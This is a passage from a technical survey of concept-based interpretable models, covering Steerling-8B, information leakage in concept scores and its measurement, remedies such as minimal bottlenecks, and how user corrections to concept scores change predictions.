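Three tokens with scores of 0.5 each give 1 − 0.5³, or about 0.88, so several moderate scores can combine into a high one. The third loss discourages the named and unnamed parts from encoding the same information. The last loss trains the unnamed part to reproduce whatever the correct named concepts leave out of h.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the released model, which has 8 billion adjustable weights, about 33,000 named concepts and about 100,000 unnamed ones found during training. A residual passes on whatever part of the hidden state neither group of concepts captures. The residual and the unnamed concepts are both side channels, so Steerling-8B is a concept-based model but not strictly a concept bottleneck model.

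Guide Labs found that more than 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module rather than the residual, and that removing the residual has little effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% includes the unnamed concepts, so it does not measure how much of a prediction passes through concepts that had names from the start.

The clearest evidence on whether the concept module reduces performance comes from training the same network with and without it. Ismail and colleagues did this at three sizes, for models that write one token after another and for diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. Average scores on five benchmarks were nearly the same either way, especially for the larger models.

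In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison over a thousandfold range of training compute. The module made predictions slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale. It takes up 4% of Steerling-8B's weights, and they project that its share would fall below 1% in the largest models. They predicted Steerling-8B's final loss to within 0.11 nats from a fit to much smaller models.

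A web summary of the same work, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size:

| Model | Training compute (Steerling-8B = 1) | Average score on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
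| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B, which had less training, scores about 11% below that average. This table doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because the models also differ in their training data and methods. LLaDA, another diffusion model, scored 10 points higher than Steerling-8B with about twice the compute, and much of its lead came from the two mathematics benchmarks.

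All of these models are small compared with the leading systems of 2026, so a constant penalty at larger scales remains a projection. Madsen and colleagues use "inherently interpretable" to mean that people can answer particular questions about the model, such as which concepts contributed to a token, not that they can understand every neuron in the network.

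## Concept scores that carry more than their concept

A concept score can be accurate and still give the label predictor information about something other than its concept, which is called leakage. Suppose a model scores bone spurs at 0.8 in moderately arthritic knees and 0.9 in severely arthritic ones. Both scores correctly round to "present", so concept accuracy is perfect. But the label predictor can use the difference between them to predict the arthritis grade, while a doctor would only think the model is slightly more confident that there is a bone spur.

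Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish leakage about the task from leakage about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga writes both as inequalities in mutual information. Let c_i be the true value of concept i, ĉ_i its score and y the task label. The score leaks information about the task if

$$I(\hat{c}_i;\, y) > I(c_i;\, y),$$

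and about another concept j if

$$I(\hat{c}_i;\, c_j) > I(c_i;\, c_j).$$

The right-hand sides are included because concepts should be informative. Severely arthritic knees often have bone spurs, so even a perfect bone-spur score reveals something about the arthritis grade. Only information beyond what the true concept provides counts as leakage.

A leaking concept score gives the label predictor more information about the grade than the true concept labels would, whereas an inaccurate detector, such as one that misses half the bone spurs, usually gives it less. Leakage occurs within the named concept scores, while a side channel passes information to the predictor outside them. Espinosa Zarlenga uses the term more broadly and counts side channels as leakage too.

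### Better predictions from worse concepts

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built an example in which each input has two features, so it is a point on a plane. Three mutually exclusive concepts divide the points into groups of 300, and the boundary between the two task labels cuts across these groups. About 60% of the points have the positive label, so always guessing "positive" would be about 60% accurate.

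The concept predictor chose the right concept for 87.0% of the points. One would expect its imperfect scores to be a worse basis for the task than the true concept labels, but they were much better:

| What the label predictor receives | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concept labels | 74.5% |
| Concept scores between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| Concept scores without limits | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

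This happens because a soft score depends on how far a point lies from the concept's boundary, so it also indicates roughly where the point is. The scores for three mutually exclusive concepts contain two independent numbers, as many as the input had. The concept predictor therefore only stretched and bent the plane a little, and the label predictor could learn almost the same boundary as a black box.

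Mahinpei and colleagues trained this model sequentially, finishing the concept predictor before using any task labels. Leakage can therefore occur even when the concept predictor isn't trained on the task, because the label predictor uses whatever information the scores happen to contain.

The example also shows how leakage can mislead someone who compares models. Predicting from the true concept labels gives only 74.5%, but the small drop from 99.3% to 95.9% suggests that the concepts are nearly sufficient. Limiting the scores to between 0 and 1 lowered performance by 6.4 percentage points, although the concepts stayed the same.

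In a more extreme test, Mahinpei and colleagues used two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They removed all images of 4s and 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". With true concept labels, the label predictor would be guessing, with 50% accuracy, but with the soft scores it reached 69%. The score for "is a 4" varied with a digit's overall appearance, presumably because some digits look more like a 4 than others, and that appearance helps to separate odd from even.

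### A label that is "c1 or c2"

Parisini and colleagues show how the score for one concept can come to reveal the label. Their model learns two yes-or-no concepts, c1 and c2, and the label is "yes" if at least one is present. The table illustrates the mechanism with invented scores.

| c1 | c2 | Label | Score for c1 without leakage | Score for c1 with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |
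| no | yes | yes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both sets of scores give the right value of c1 after rounding. In the last column, however, any score above 0.1 means that the label is "yes", so the label predictor can work without the score for c2. If a user sets c1 to its true value of "no" in the second row, the score drops to the level that meant "neither concept is present", and the predictor can give the wrong label even though the intervention was correct.

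In the experiment, Parisini and colleagues compared three models. In the model with hard scores and independent training, the estimates for c1 were close to 0 or 1, apart from a few uncertain cases near 0.5. In a jointly trained model with soft scores and a concept weight λ of 1, the estimates for c1 also varied with the value of c2 and with the label. When λ was 0.01, they followed the label more closely than they followed c1. Concept accuracy was essentially the same for the first two models, so it did not reveal that the second model's estimates for c1 also depended on c2 and the label.

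Parisini and colleagues illustrate the practical harm with a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its concepts include tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread to other organs, but none of the model's concepts covers that. If the biopsy data contain hints of metastasis, training may encode them in the tumour-grade score because this improves the recommendations.

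An oncologist would then read the score as a tumour grade, although the label predictor receives a mixture of grade and metastasis. Correcting the grade would also overwrite the information about metastasis, so the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turn the two forms of leakage into scores between 0 and 1. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of concept i is

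$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i;\, y) - I(c_i;\, y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where H(y) is the entropy of the label, meaning the uncertainty about it before anything else is known. For leakage between concepts, they first put the mutual information of any two quantities a and b on a common scale:

$$N(a, b) = \frac{I(a;\, b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}.$$

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) of concepts i and j is the amount by which this value is higher for the two scores than for the two true concepts:

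$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\!\big(0,\; N(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big).$$

A negative difference means the model learned the concept badly, so the formulas set the difference to zero. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its ICL is the average over pairs of concepts.

To apply the formulas to the leaking scores in the table, suppose that all four rows are equally common. Three of the four labels are "yes", so the label's entropy is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true value of c1 removes 0.31 bits, because the label is certain when c1 is present, which is half the time, and equally likely to be "yes" or "no" otherwise. The leaking score removes all 0.81 bits, so its CTL is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or about 0.62.

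For ICL, suppose that the score for c2 is clean. The true concepts are independent, so they share no information. But the leaking score for c1 reveals c2 whenever c1 is absent, so the two scores share 0.5 bits of information. The c1 score has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the c2 score has an entropy of 1 bit, so the ICL is 0.5/√(1.5 × 1), or about 0.41.

Real scores can take any value on a scale, so counting cases, as in this example, does not work. Parisini and colleagues instead estimate the quantities from the distances between neighbouring data points.

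They then tested whether the leakage scores predict how a model behaves under intervention. They replaced every concept score with its true value and compared the resulting accuracy with that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. The difference is the accuracy lost to leakage. In one example, two models for computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes both had perfect concept accuracy and perfect task accuracy. After the corrections, the model with the larger λ lost no accuracy, while the other, which had clearly higher CTL and ICL, lost 67 percentage points.

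Parisini and colleagues repeated this with dozens of models in each of eight settings, including CUB birds and skin lesions. The correlation between leakage score and lost accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, trains small networks to predict each concept from the scores of the others, and its values vary a good deal from run to run. Its correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. CTL and ICL both had their weakest correlations on the skin lesions, where CTL's was 0.49. That accounts for only about a quarter of the differences in lost accuracy between models, so a doctor should not rely on a low CTL alone.

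These models differed mainly in λ and in whether their scores were probabilities or logits. Comparisons between different designs need more care. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both leakage scores for four kinds of concept-based model. An energy-based model had by far the lowest values, with a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of zero. It predicts the label from the image rather than from its concept scores, so the concept scores can't leak information into the prediction, but they don't explain it either.

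*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a test that doesn't require estimating mutual information. The test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that a photograph of a crow may get the labels of a gull, and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the species, so a model that uses only the concept values should do no better than chance. Models with hard scores stayed at or near chance, but a Label-Free model remained far more accurate because its label predictor could infer the species from the continuous scores, as other models could when their concepts were random words.

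### Four causes

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to find out which design choices produce leakage.

The first is too little weight on the concept labels. Leakage fell as λ rose from low to moderate values, but it never reached zero in models with soft scores. At very high values, leakage rose again on the coloured shapes, and on one small dataset, models with a λ of 10 or more exceeded 90% task accuracy in only three of five training runs.

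Leakage also occurs because a score can carry more information than the concept needs. A yes-or-no concept has two possible values, but a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and a logit can be any real number. Models that used logits leaked more than models that used probabilities, even at the best λ.

A missing concept also causes leakage, because the model can improve its predictions by encoding the missing information in the scores for the remaining concepts. Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts from five datasets and trained models at three values of λ. Leakage increased in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and λ.

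Mahinpei and colleagues had already seen this in a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least two are present. Given only two of the concepts, the label is certain when they agree and equally likely to be "yes" or "no" when they differ, so their true values allow at most 75% accuracy. Jointly trained models with only those two concepts exceeded 90% for small enough values of λ. The scores for both concepts also contained information about the third.

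The two named scores still carried some information about the missing third concept after Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed neuron meant to learn it. What the neuron learned varied from run to run.

The remaining cause is a label predictor that is too simple for the task. If the label depends on a combination of concepts that a weighted sum cannot express, training can distort the scores until a weighted sum can predict the label. Parisini and colleagues added such combinations to three tasks and kept a single layer of weights as the label predictor. Leakage increased in seven of nine cases, and a high λ usually did not prevent it.

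This last result is a problem for anyone who wants readable models. Builders choose a single layer of weights because a person can follow it from the scores to the label. If the true relationship between concepts and label is more complicated, the layer may stay simple only because the scores carry the extra complexity, where nobody can see it. A more flexible label predictor, such as the rule memory of Debot and colleagues, can express more combinations of concepts, so the scores need to carry less of that complexity.

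### Leakage in concept embeddings

Concept embedding models replace each single number with a vector, so they have far more room for leakage. The training loss compares only the concept scores with the concept labels, so the vectors can also hold any other information about the image.

Parisini and colleagues could not compute CTL and ICL for the vectors, because estimates of mutual information are not comparable between a list of 16 numbers and a single yes-or-no value. Instead, they measured how much information the vectors contained about the label. Models whose vectors contained more of it predicted the label more accurately, whereas concept accuracy had no such relationship with task accuracy. They also cite an earlier experiment on the birds, in which removing up to 90% of the concepts barely changed these models' accuracy. This would be hard to explain if the models relied mainly on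 the named concepts.

In ordinary bottleneck models, raising λ reduces leakage about other concepts. In concept embedding models, raising λ made the scores that a user sees cleaner, but it also made each vector that the label predictor receives more informative about both its own concept and the other concepts.

Making random corrections during training causes another kind of leakage. Each correction selects the vector that matches the true concept value, "present" or "absent", so the model can improve its training results by putting more information about the label into the matching vector than into the other one. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it in two of five datasets, including the birds. When a user corrects a bird's wing colour in such a model, the answer may improve partly because the label predictor receives a more informative vector. Good results under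 intervention are therefore weak evidence that these models use their concepts properly.

### Hard scores and their cost

Rounding each score to yes or no removes the decimals that carry most of the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts reveal nothing about the label. Soft scores still gave high task accuracy, but rounding them reduced it to about 50%, as expected for uninformative concepts.

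Rounding alone may leave a smaller leak, because a model could make mistakes in a pattern that depends on the label. Independent training prevents this leak because the label predictor never trains on those mistakes. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in models that combined hard scores with independent training.

The cost is lower accuracy. The results below come from Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*.

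| Model | Birds (CUB) | Animals (AwA2) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard scores, independent training | 64.4% | 83.6% |
| Soft scores, independent training | 63.9% | 85.2% |
| Soft scores, joint training | 70.8% | 87.6% |
| Autoregressive model | 76.1% | 88.4% |
| Black box | 91.9% | 89.3% |

On the bird data, soft scores did not help with independent training. They helped only when joint training could fit them to the task, which is also when leakage is easiest.

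The autoregressive model predicts the concepts one at a time, using its earlier predictions for each new one. If it has predicted that a bird has a hooked beak, it can adjust its estimate for talons. The final scores are still hard, but they are more consistent with one another than separate predictions would be. This probably helps most on the bird data, where every species has its own fixed pattern of concept labels.

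*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) traces this design to 2022 work by Havasi and colleagues, and notes that predicting the concepts in sequence is slow. When a user corrects one concept, the model also has to draw many samples to update the others. The later stochastic concept bottleneck model avoids the sequence by learning a single probability distribution over all the concepts. Modelling dependencies between concepts could in principle create a new route for leakage, but *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* found no sign of this in its own model of that kind.

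### The minimal bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training loss requires each score to contain its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. For example, logits of 2 and 5 both mean "bone spur present" and differ little in concept loss, but the label predictor can use the difference between them.

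They therefore penalise the information that a score z_j has about the image x beyond the true concept c_j, which is I(z_j; x | c_j). Nobody can compute this directly for a deep network, so they use an upper limit. A second function, t, predicts the score from the concept label alone. For a yes-or-no concept it returns 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". If the scores include random noise with a variance of 1, then

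$$I(z_j;\, x \mid c_j) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g_j(x) - t(c_j))^2\big],$$

where the right-hand side is half the average squared distance between the score and its target. The full training loss is

$$L_Y + \beta \sum_j L_C + \gamma \sum_j \big(z_j - t(c_j)\big)^2.$$

The first two terms come from joint training. The third pulls the scores of all x-rays with a bone spur towards 3, so the scores can encode less about anything else. The weight γ (gamma) sets how strong this pull is.

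To measure how much extra information remains in the concept scores, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties off the concept list. They then tested how much better a classifier could predict an omitted property when given the scores as well as the true concepts, rather than the true concepts alone. The table gives this improvement as a percentage of the total uncertainty about the property, followed by task accuracy. MPI3D is a set of artificial scenes in which the task is to name an object's shape, and the omitted property is the object's horizontal position. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in 10 classes.

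| Model | MPI3D: leftover / accuracy | CIFAR-10: leftover / accuracy | CUB: leftover / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 35.0% / 100% | 19.8% / 72.1% | 3.8% / 77.4% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% / 99.9% | 18.5% / 73.8% | 3.8% / 77.6% |
| Concept embeddings | 43.2% / 100% | 27.2% / 73.1% | 3.9% / 77.5% |
| Autoregressive, hard scores | 28.2% / 24.2% | 18.2% / 68.9% | 3.9% / 75.5% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7% / 92.7% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 3.4% / 78.3% |
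| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% / 24.9% | 17.6% / 70.5% | 2.4% / 73.5% |

The MPI3D column shows leakage most clearly. Almudévar and colleagues selected the scenes so that the listed concepts and the horizontal position together determine the shape. Models restricted to the listed concepts were right only about a quarter of the time. The ordinary bottleneck model's 99.9% task accuracy therefore depended mostly on leakage, even though its concept accuracy was 100%.

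The autoregressive model has low accuracy but a large leftover because Almudévar and colleagues measured its scores before rounding. They object that such a model's internal scores remain impure. That impurity matters to anyone inspecting the scores, but it does not affect the explanation of the prediction, because the label predictor receives only the rounded values.

The minimal bottleneck worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty reduced the leftover only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely is difficult when images vary a lot. On the birds, the strong penalty lowered concept accuracy only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%. The researchers don't consider the loss of task accuracy a defect, because the lost accuracy came from information that the concepts don't describe.

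Galliamov and colleagues report higher accuracy and less impurity in the concept scores after adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty limits all the information the scores hold about the image, while the rest of the loss preserves their information about the label. For a jointly trained model with soft scores, task accuracy on the bird images rose from 70.8% to about 72.7%, and the Oracle Impurity Score fell from 4.7 to 2.0.

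The gain in accuracy may be real, but the evidence that leakage fell is weak. Parisini and colleagues found that the Oracle Impurity Score is well above zero even for hard models, which by construction hardly leak. Galliamov and colleagues' own results show the same flaw, since the hard, independently trained model scores 3.8 and so looks leakier than the soft model with the penalty. They also show that ordinary bottleneck models retained less information about the image than the versions with the penalty, although the penalty should reduce that information.

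### The case for benign leakage

All these remedies treat leakage as a fault, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of it is necessary. The premises are that real concept lists are usually insufficient and that people won't accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for an explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga supports the second with user studies. If both are true, a useful model must give its label predictor some information that no pure concept score could contain.

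The next step is to show that this information need not do harm. Suppose that each concept's representation has two parts, one that an intervention overwrites and a remainder R that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- The remainder holds everything about the label that the concepts miss: I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c).
- The part that an intervention overwrites adds as much information about the label as the true concept would add to the other concepts.

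The second condition rules out hidden duplicates, such as an unnamed neuron that also detects bone spurs.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. The program sets every concept to its true value, recomputes the prediction, and penalises errors in the label:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid c_1, \ldots, c_k \text{ set to their true values})),\, y\big)\Big].$$

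A short derivation connects this term to the first condition. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concepts and the remainder are known:

$$H(y \mid c, R) = H(y \mid c) - I(y;\, R \mid c).$$

Training cannot change H(y | c), which depends only on the data. It can lower the loss only by raising I(y; R | c), which means making the remainder R carry information about y that the concepts c lack.

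There is no such proof for the second condition. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that networks tend to learn the simplest solution that works. Since the program supplies the true bone-spur value at every step, using that value should be simpler than learning a second bone-spur detector and encoding its output elsewhere. This is a hypothesis, but one experiment supports it. Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 neurons in an ordinary black box with the true values of 22 bird attributes during training. No part of the loss compared the neurons' own outputs with the attributes. Even so, once the neurons were no longer overwritten, each was on average about 81% likely to be more active for a bird with its attribute than for a bird without it, compared with 50% by chance.

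The main experiments also used only 22 bird attributes. Several leaking models had responded badly to corrections, including one with logits and joint training, a concept embedding model trained without random corrections, and the side-channel model with 500 unnamed neurons that beat the strict one by 26 percentage points. With the extra term, all of them became more accurate as users corrected more concepts.

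Results on four other collections of concepts and images were similar, with two qualifications. On photographs of scenes with only about 20 examples per class, the unnamed neurons could memorise the training images, so Espinosa Zarlenga had to switch off a random 75% of these neurons at each training step. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 attributes, some models with a single number per concept were initially more accurate than the strict model but became less accurate as corrections were made. In these models, each correction replaces the number that contains the leaked information, so that information is lost.

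That last result narrows the dispute considerably. An intervention replaces a single-number score entirely, so no leaked information survives and the score can hardly meet the conditions for benign leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage most successfully in vectors and unnamed neurons, and the unnamed neurons count as a side channel under the stricter terminology. Both sides' experiments point to the same danger when the leakage is inside a single score, such as the tumour grade that also encodes metastasis.

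### Two meanings of "interpretable"

The remaining disagreement is partly about what "interpretable" means. Parisini and colleagues consider a model interpretable if a person can trace its output to the values of meaningful concepts and nothing else. By this standard, a model that gains 26 points from 500 unnamed neurons is not interpretable, however well it responds to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga objects that researchers have no agreed way to measure interpretability, so they cannot test the claim that leakage destroys it. The alternative is to use the measures the field already relies on: whether the concept scores are accurate, whether corrections improve the answer, and whether the label predictor gives weight to sensible concepts. The model with 500 neurons does well on all three.

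But these measures may be unable to detect the problem. Parisini and colleagues show that concept embedding models with severe leakage can still respond well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga takes similar results as evidence that leakage is harmless, while Parisini and colleagues take them as evidence that the test is too weak. The results fit both readings, because a model that responds to a corrected concept uses that concept but may also use other information. Despite objections, the stricter claim that a model uses nothing else is at least partly testable, by checking how many of its predictions can be reconstructed from its rounded concept scores.

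Espinosa Zarlenga's standard may be enough for a user who mainly wants correct answers, but an oncologist needs more. If the biopsy model stored its evidence of metastasis in unnamed neurons, correcting the tumour grade would no longer erase that evidence, but the oncologist still could not see it, or overrule it if a scan had shown no metastasis. Hidden information may also become unreliable on images unlike the training data, which Espinosa Zarlenga accepts as a legitimate concern.

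Parisini and colleagues recommend testing the concept list before building the full model. They suggest training several label predictors, from a weighted sum to a flexible network, on the true concept labels. If only the weighted sum does badly, it is too simple for the task. If even the flexible network does badly, the list is missing a concept, such as metastasis. If nobody can supply the missing labels, Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model with the available data.

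## Changing a concept score to change the prediction

In an intervention, the user replaces one or more concept scores with chosen values, leaves the others unchanged, and reruns the label predictor on the edited list to get a new prediction. Parisini and colleagues used interventions to replace a model's concept scores with their true values and test how much damage leakage does.

In the invented knee example, the scores were 0.9 for joint narrowing, 0.2 for bone spur and 0.1 for calcification, which gave a total of 0.65 and a 66% probability of severe arthritis. Suppose a radiologist sees a clear bone spur and changes its score from 0.2 to 1. The total becomes

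$$-2.5 + 3(0.9) + 2(1) + 0.5(0.1) = 2.25,$$

and the probability rises to 90%. The correction applies only to this x-ray. The model's weights don't change, so it may well miss a similar spur in the next patient.

### What the new prediction means

A reader could take the 90% as the answer to any of three questions:

- What would this model predict if its bone-spur score were 1?
- Does this patient have severe arthritis?
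- How would the arthritis change if a surgeon removed the spur?

An intervention shows only what the model predicts with the changed score. Whether the prediction is right also depends on whether the spur is real, the other two scores are right and the weights are sensible. If the radiologist mistook a scratch on the film for a spur, the model would still return 90% for severe arthritis.

Setting the spur score to 0 lowers the predicted probability to 56%, but this doesn't show what surgery would achieve, which depends on cause and effect in the body. Koh and colleagues use swelling as an example. If swelling accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it, inducing swelling in a healthy knee would leave the arthritis grade unchanged. A model can still use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting a wrong swelling score can still improve the prediction.

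Knowing how the model responds to a changed concept score is useful in itself, because it lets a user test an explanation. If joint narrowing drove the prediction, setting its score to 0 should change the probability substantially. Doing so lowers the probability from 66% to 11%.

### Models that resist correction

In a multi-task network, correcting a concept score does not change the label, because the network does not compute the label from its concept scores. With a side channel, a correction affects the prediction but may leave part of the error in place. Suppose a radiologist decides an apparent spur is a scratch and changes its score from 1 to 0, which lowers the total by 2. If an unnamed neuron also responds to the scratch and adds 1.5 to the total, that 1.5 remains after the correction.

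Models that represent concepts as vectors can have a different problem. *Measuring What Matters* examines a probabilistic design in which a correction replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". If the model can't detect a concept, the two learned vectors end up nearly identical. A correction then has almost no effect, even though users most need to correct the concepts that the model can't detect.

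### Choosing the replacement value

If the label predictor takes yes-or-no values or probabilities, the replacement is 0 or 1. Logits need a different replacement, because a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues chose the replacements for their bird models from each concept's logits over the training images. They used the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of those logits fall below, to mark a concept as present, and the 5th percentile to mark it as absent.

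Almudévar and colleagues object that this procedure has no basis in probability theory. Let z be the logit and c the true concept. By Bayes' rule, the logits to expect when the concept is present follow from

$$p(z \mid c) = \frac{p(c \mid z)\, p(z)}{p(c)},$$

which depends on how common each logit is and how common the concept is. A fixed percentile does not come out of this calculation. A rare concept shows what can go wrong. If 2% of the training birds have a hooked beak, and the detector gives all of them the highest logits, the 95th percentile belongs to a bird without a hooked beak. Marking the concept as present would then insert a value typical of its absence. Koh and colleagues kept only attributes that apply to at least 10 of the 200 species, so their rarest attributes are close to this limit.

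Any replacement value has another problem if a logit also encodes something besides its concept, because no single number can then represent only the concept's presence. The minimal bottleneck of Almudévar and colleagues avoids this by training each yes-or-no score towards 3 or −3, and a correction inserts the same number. In their tests, correcting several concepts sometimes increased an ordinary bottleneck model's error. Minimal models with a weak or medium penalty gained most from corrections, except on the animal photographs, where the scores held little extra information and all methods did about equally well.

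Label-Free models have no natural value for "present" either, since their scores imitate rescaled CLIP similarities. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tested such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes. Its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after 50 correct replacements in random order. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds to the score instead of replacing it. Adding half of the 90th percentile of the positive scores gave the best balance between fixing wrong predictions and preserving right ones.

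### Simulated corrections on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested how much corrections help by simulating them. A program replaced the model's concept scores for test images with the recorded concept labels. For the knee images, it replaced the scores in a fixed order that the researchers had worked out on separate validation images.

Replacing the values of two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the replacement values came from one radiologist, whereas several readers contributed to the severity grades. Koh and colleagues see this as a hint that a radiologist and a model could together outperform either alone, but note that only studies with people could establish this.

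How much the corrections helped depended on the training method. The independent model was slightly worse than the other two without corrections, but it was the best once the program had replaced all ten scores. Its label predictor had been trained on true concept values, which it now received, while the other two models' label predictors had not.

A joint model with weak concept supervision (a λ of 0.01) got slightly worse when it received the true concept values, because its scores no longer measured the concepts closely. Corrections were also less effective when the label predictor was a single layer of weights instead of a small neural network. Koh and colleagues could not explain this, since task and concept accuracy were similar before the corrections, so those two measures are not enough to predict how a model will respond to a user's corrections.

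On the birds, the program replaced related attributes together, on the assumption that a person asked about the wing would name its colour rather than answer a question about each possible colour. It left out body parts that the photograph didn't show. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups of corrections, partly because the random order included many questions irrelevant to the bird. The independent model again gained most. A joint model whose label predictor received probabilities instead of logits also improved more with corrections than the standard joint model, although it made more errors before any corrections.

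Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these results are optimistic. The simulated expert never makes a mistake, and in the bird dataset, the "true" concept values are species-wide labels, which already contain information about the correct species. The experiments with real users in the next section drop both assumptions.

### Which concept to correct first

A specialist won't check 112 attributes for every image, so the order of corrections matters. A simple policy is to start with the most uncertain concept, the one whose score is closest to 0.5. In the knee example, that is the bone spur, at 0.2. However, this policy ignores how much correcting the concept would change the prediction.

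Expected information gain takes this into account. For each concept, the program computes how uncertain the label would be after a "yes" and after a "no", then averages the two, weighted by how likely each answer is. For joint narrowing, a "yes" is 90% likely and would move the probability of severe arthritis to 72%, while a "no" would move it to 11%. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.82 bits, compared with 0.88 for the bone spur and 0.93 for calcification, so this policy would start with joint narrowing.

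*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares the policies on several models. The table shows the task accuracy of a stochastic concept bottleneck model, which learns one probability distribution over all the concepts.

| Order of corrections | Birds (CUB) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 69.9% | 70.9% |
| Five, in random order | 76.1% | 67.4% |
| Five, most uncertain first | 87.9% | 71.4% |
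| Five, by expected information gain | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Neither policy is best on both datasets, but both are clearly better than a random order. On CIFAR-10, the model was less accurate after five correct answers in random order than after none. This is related to how the stochastic model adjusts the concepts that the user did not correct.

### How one correction can update related concepts

In the basic bottleneck model, correcting one score leaves all the others unchanged. But a person who learned that a bird's crown is black would also reconsider whether its throat is black, because birds with black crowns usually have black throats.

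The stochastic model captures such relationships by treating the logits as draws from a joint normal distribution. When a user corrects a concept, the program searches a 99% confidence region for the logit that best fits the correction, then shifts the other logits according to their correlations with it. If the model was very uncertain about the concept, its logit can change a lot, which may shift other concepts in the wrong direction.

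*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, from November 2026, avoids the search by using a fixed number of "profiles", which are typical combinations of concepts. For image x, the model gives each profile k a weight π_k and estimates the probability p_kj that concept j is present under that profile. Within a profile, the concepts are independent. Suppose the user supplies the true values of a set S of concepts, and L_k is the probability of those answers under profile k. Bayes' rule then gives new weights, and with them a new estimate for every other concept:

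$$\pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k L_k}{\sum_l \pi_l L_l}, \qquad p(c_j = 1 \mid x, c_S) = \sum_k \pi_k'\, p_{kj}.$$

In an invented example, a dark, blurry photograph fits two profiles equally well. The crown and throat each have a 90% chance of being black under the "black all over" profile and a 10% chance under the "brightly coloured" profile, so the estimated chance of a black throat is 50%. If the user confirms that the crown is black, the weight of the first profile rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the estimate for the throat becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

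In the tests, the user always corrected the most uncertain concept first. The last two columns show task accuracy averaged over all numbers of corrections. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Model | Birds, no corrections | Birds, five corrections | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard scores, no links between concepts | 67.3% | 76.8% | 81.9% | 45.2% |
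| Stochastic | 69.9% | 87.5% | 83.0% | 48.5% |
| Latent class | 72.4% | 96.9% | 84.5% | 51.0% |

(The 87.5% differs slightly from the 87.9% in the earlier table because it averages more training runs.)

The jump to 96.9% on the birds is partly due to the species-wide labels, which let a few corrections rule out most of the 200 species. On the other two datasets, the latent class model beat the stochastic one by an average of only 1.5 to 2.6 points. But it was much faster, taking 1 to 3 milliseconds to update 512 images after 10 corrections, compared with about a second for the stochastic model. The profiles can also supply the concept scores in a concept embedding model, where they raised average accuracy under correction on the birds from 87.5% to 99.3%.

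### Training with simulated corrections

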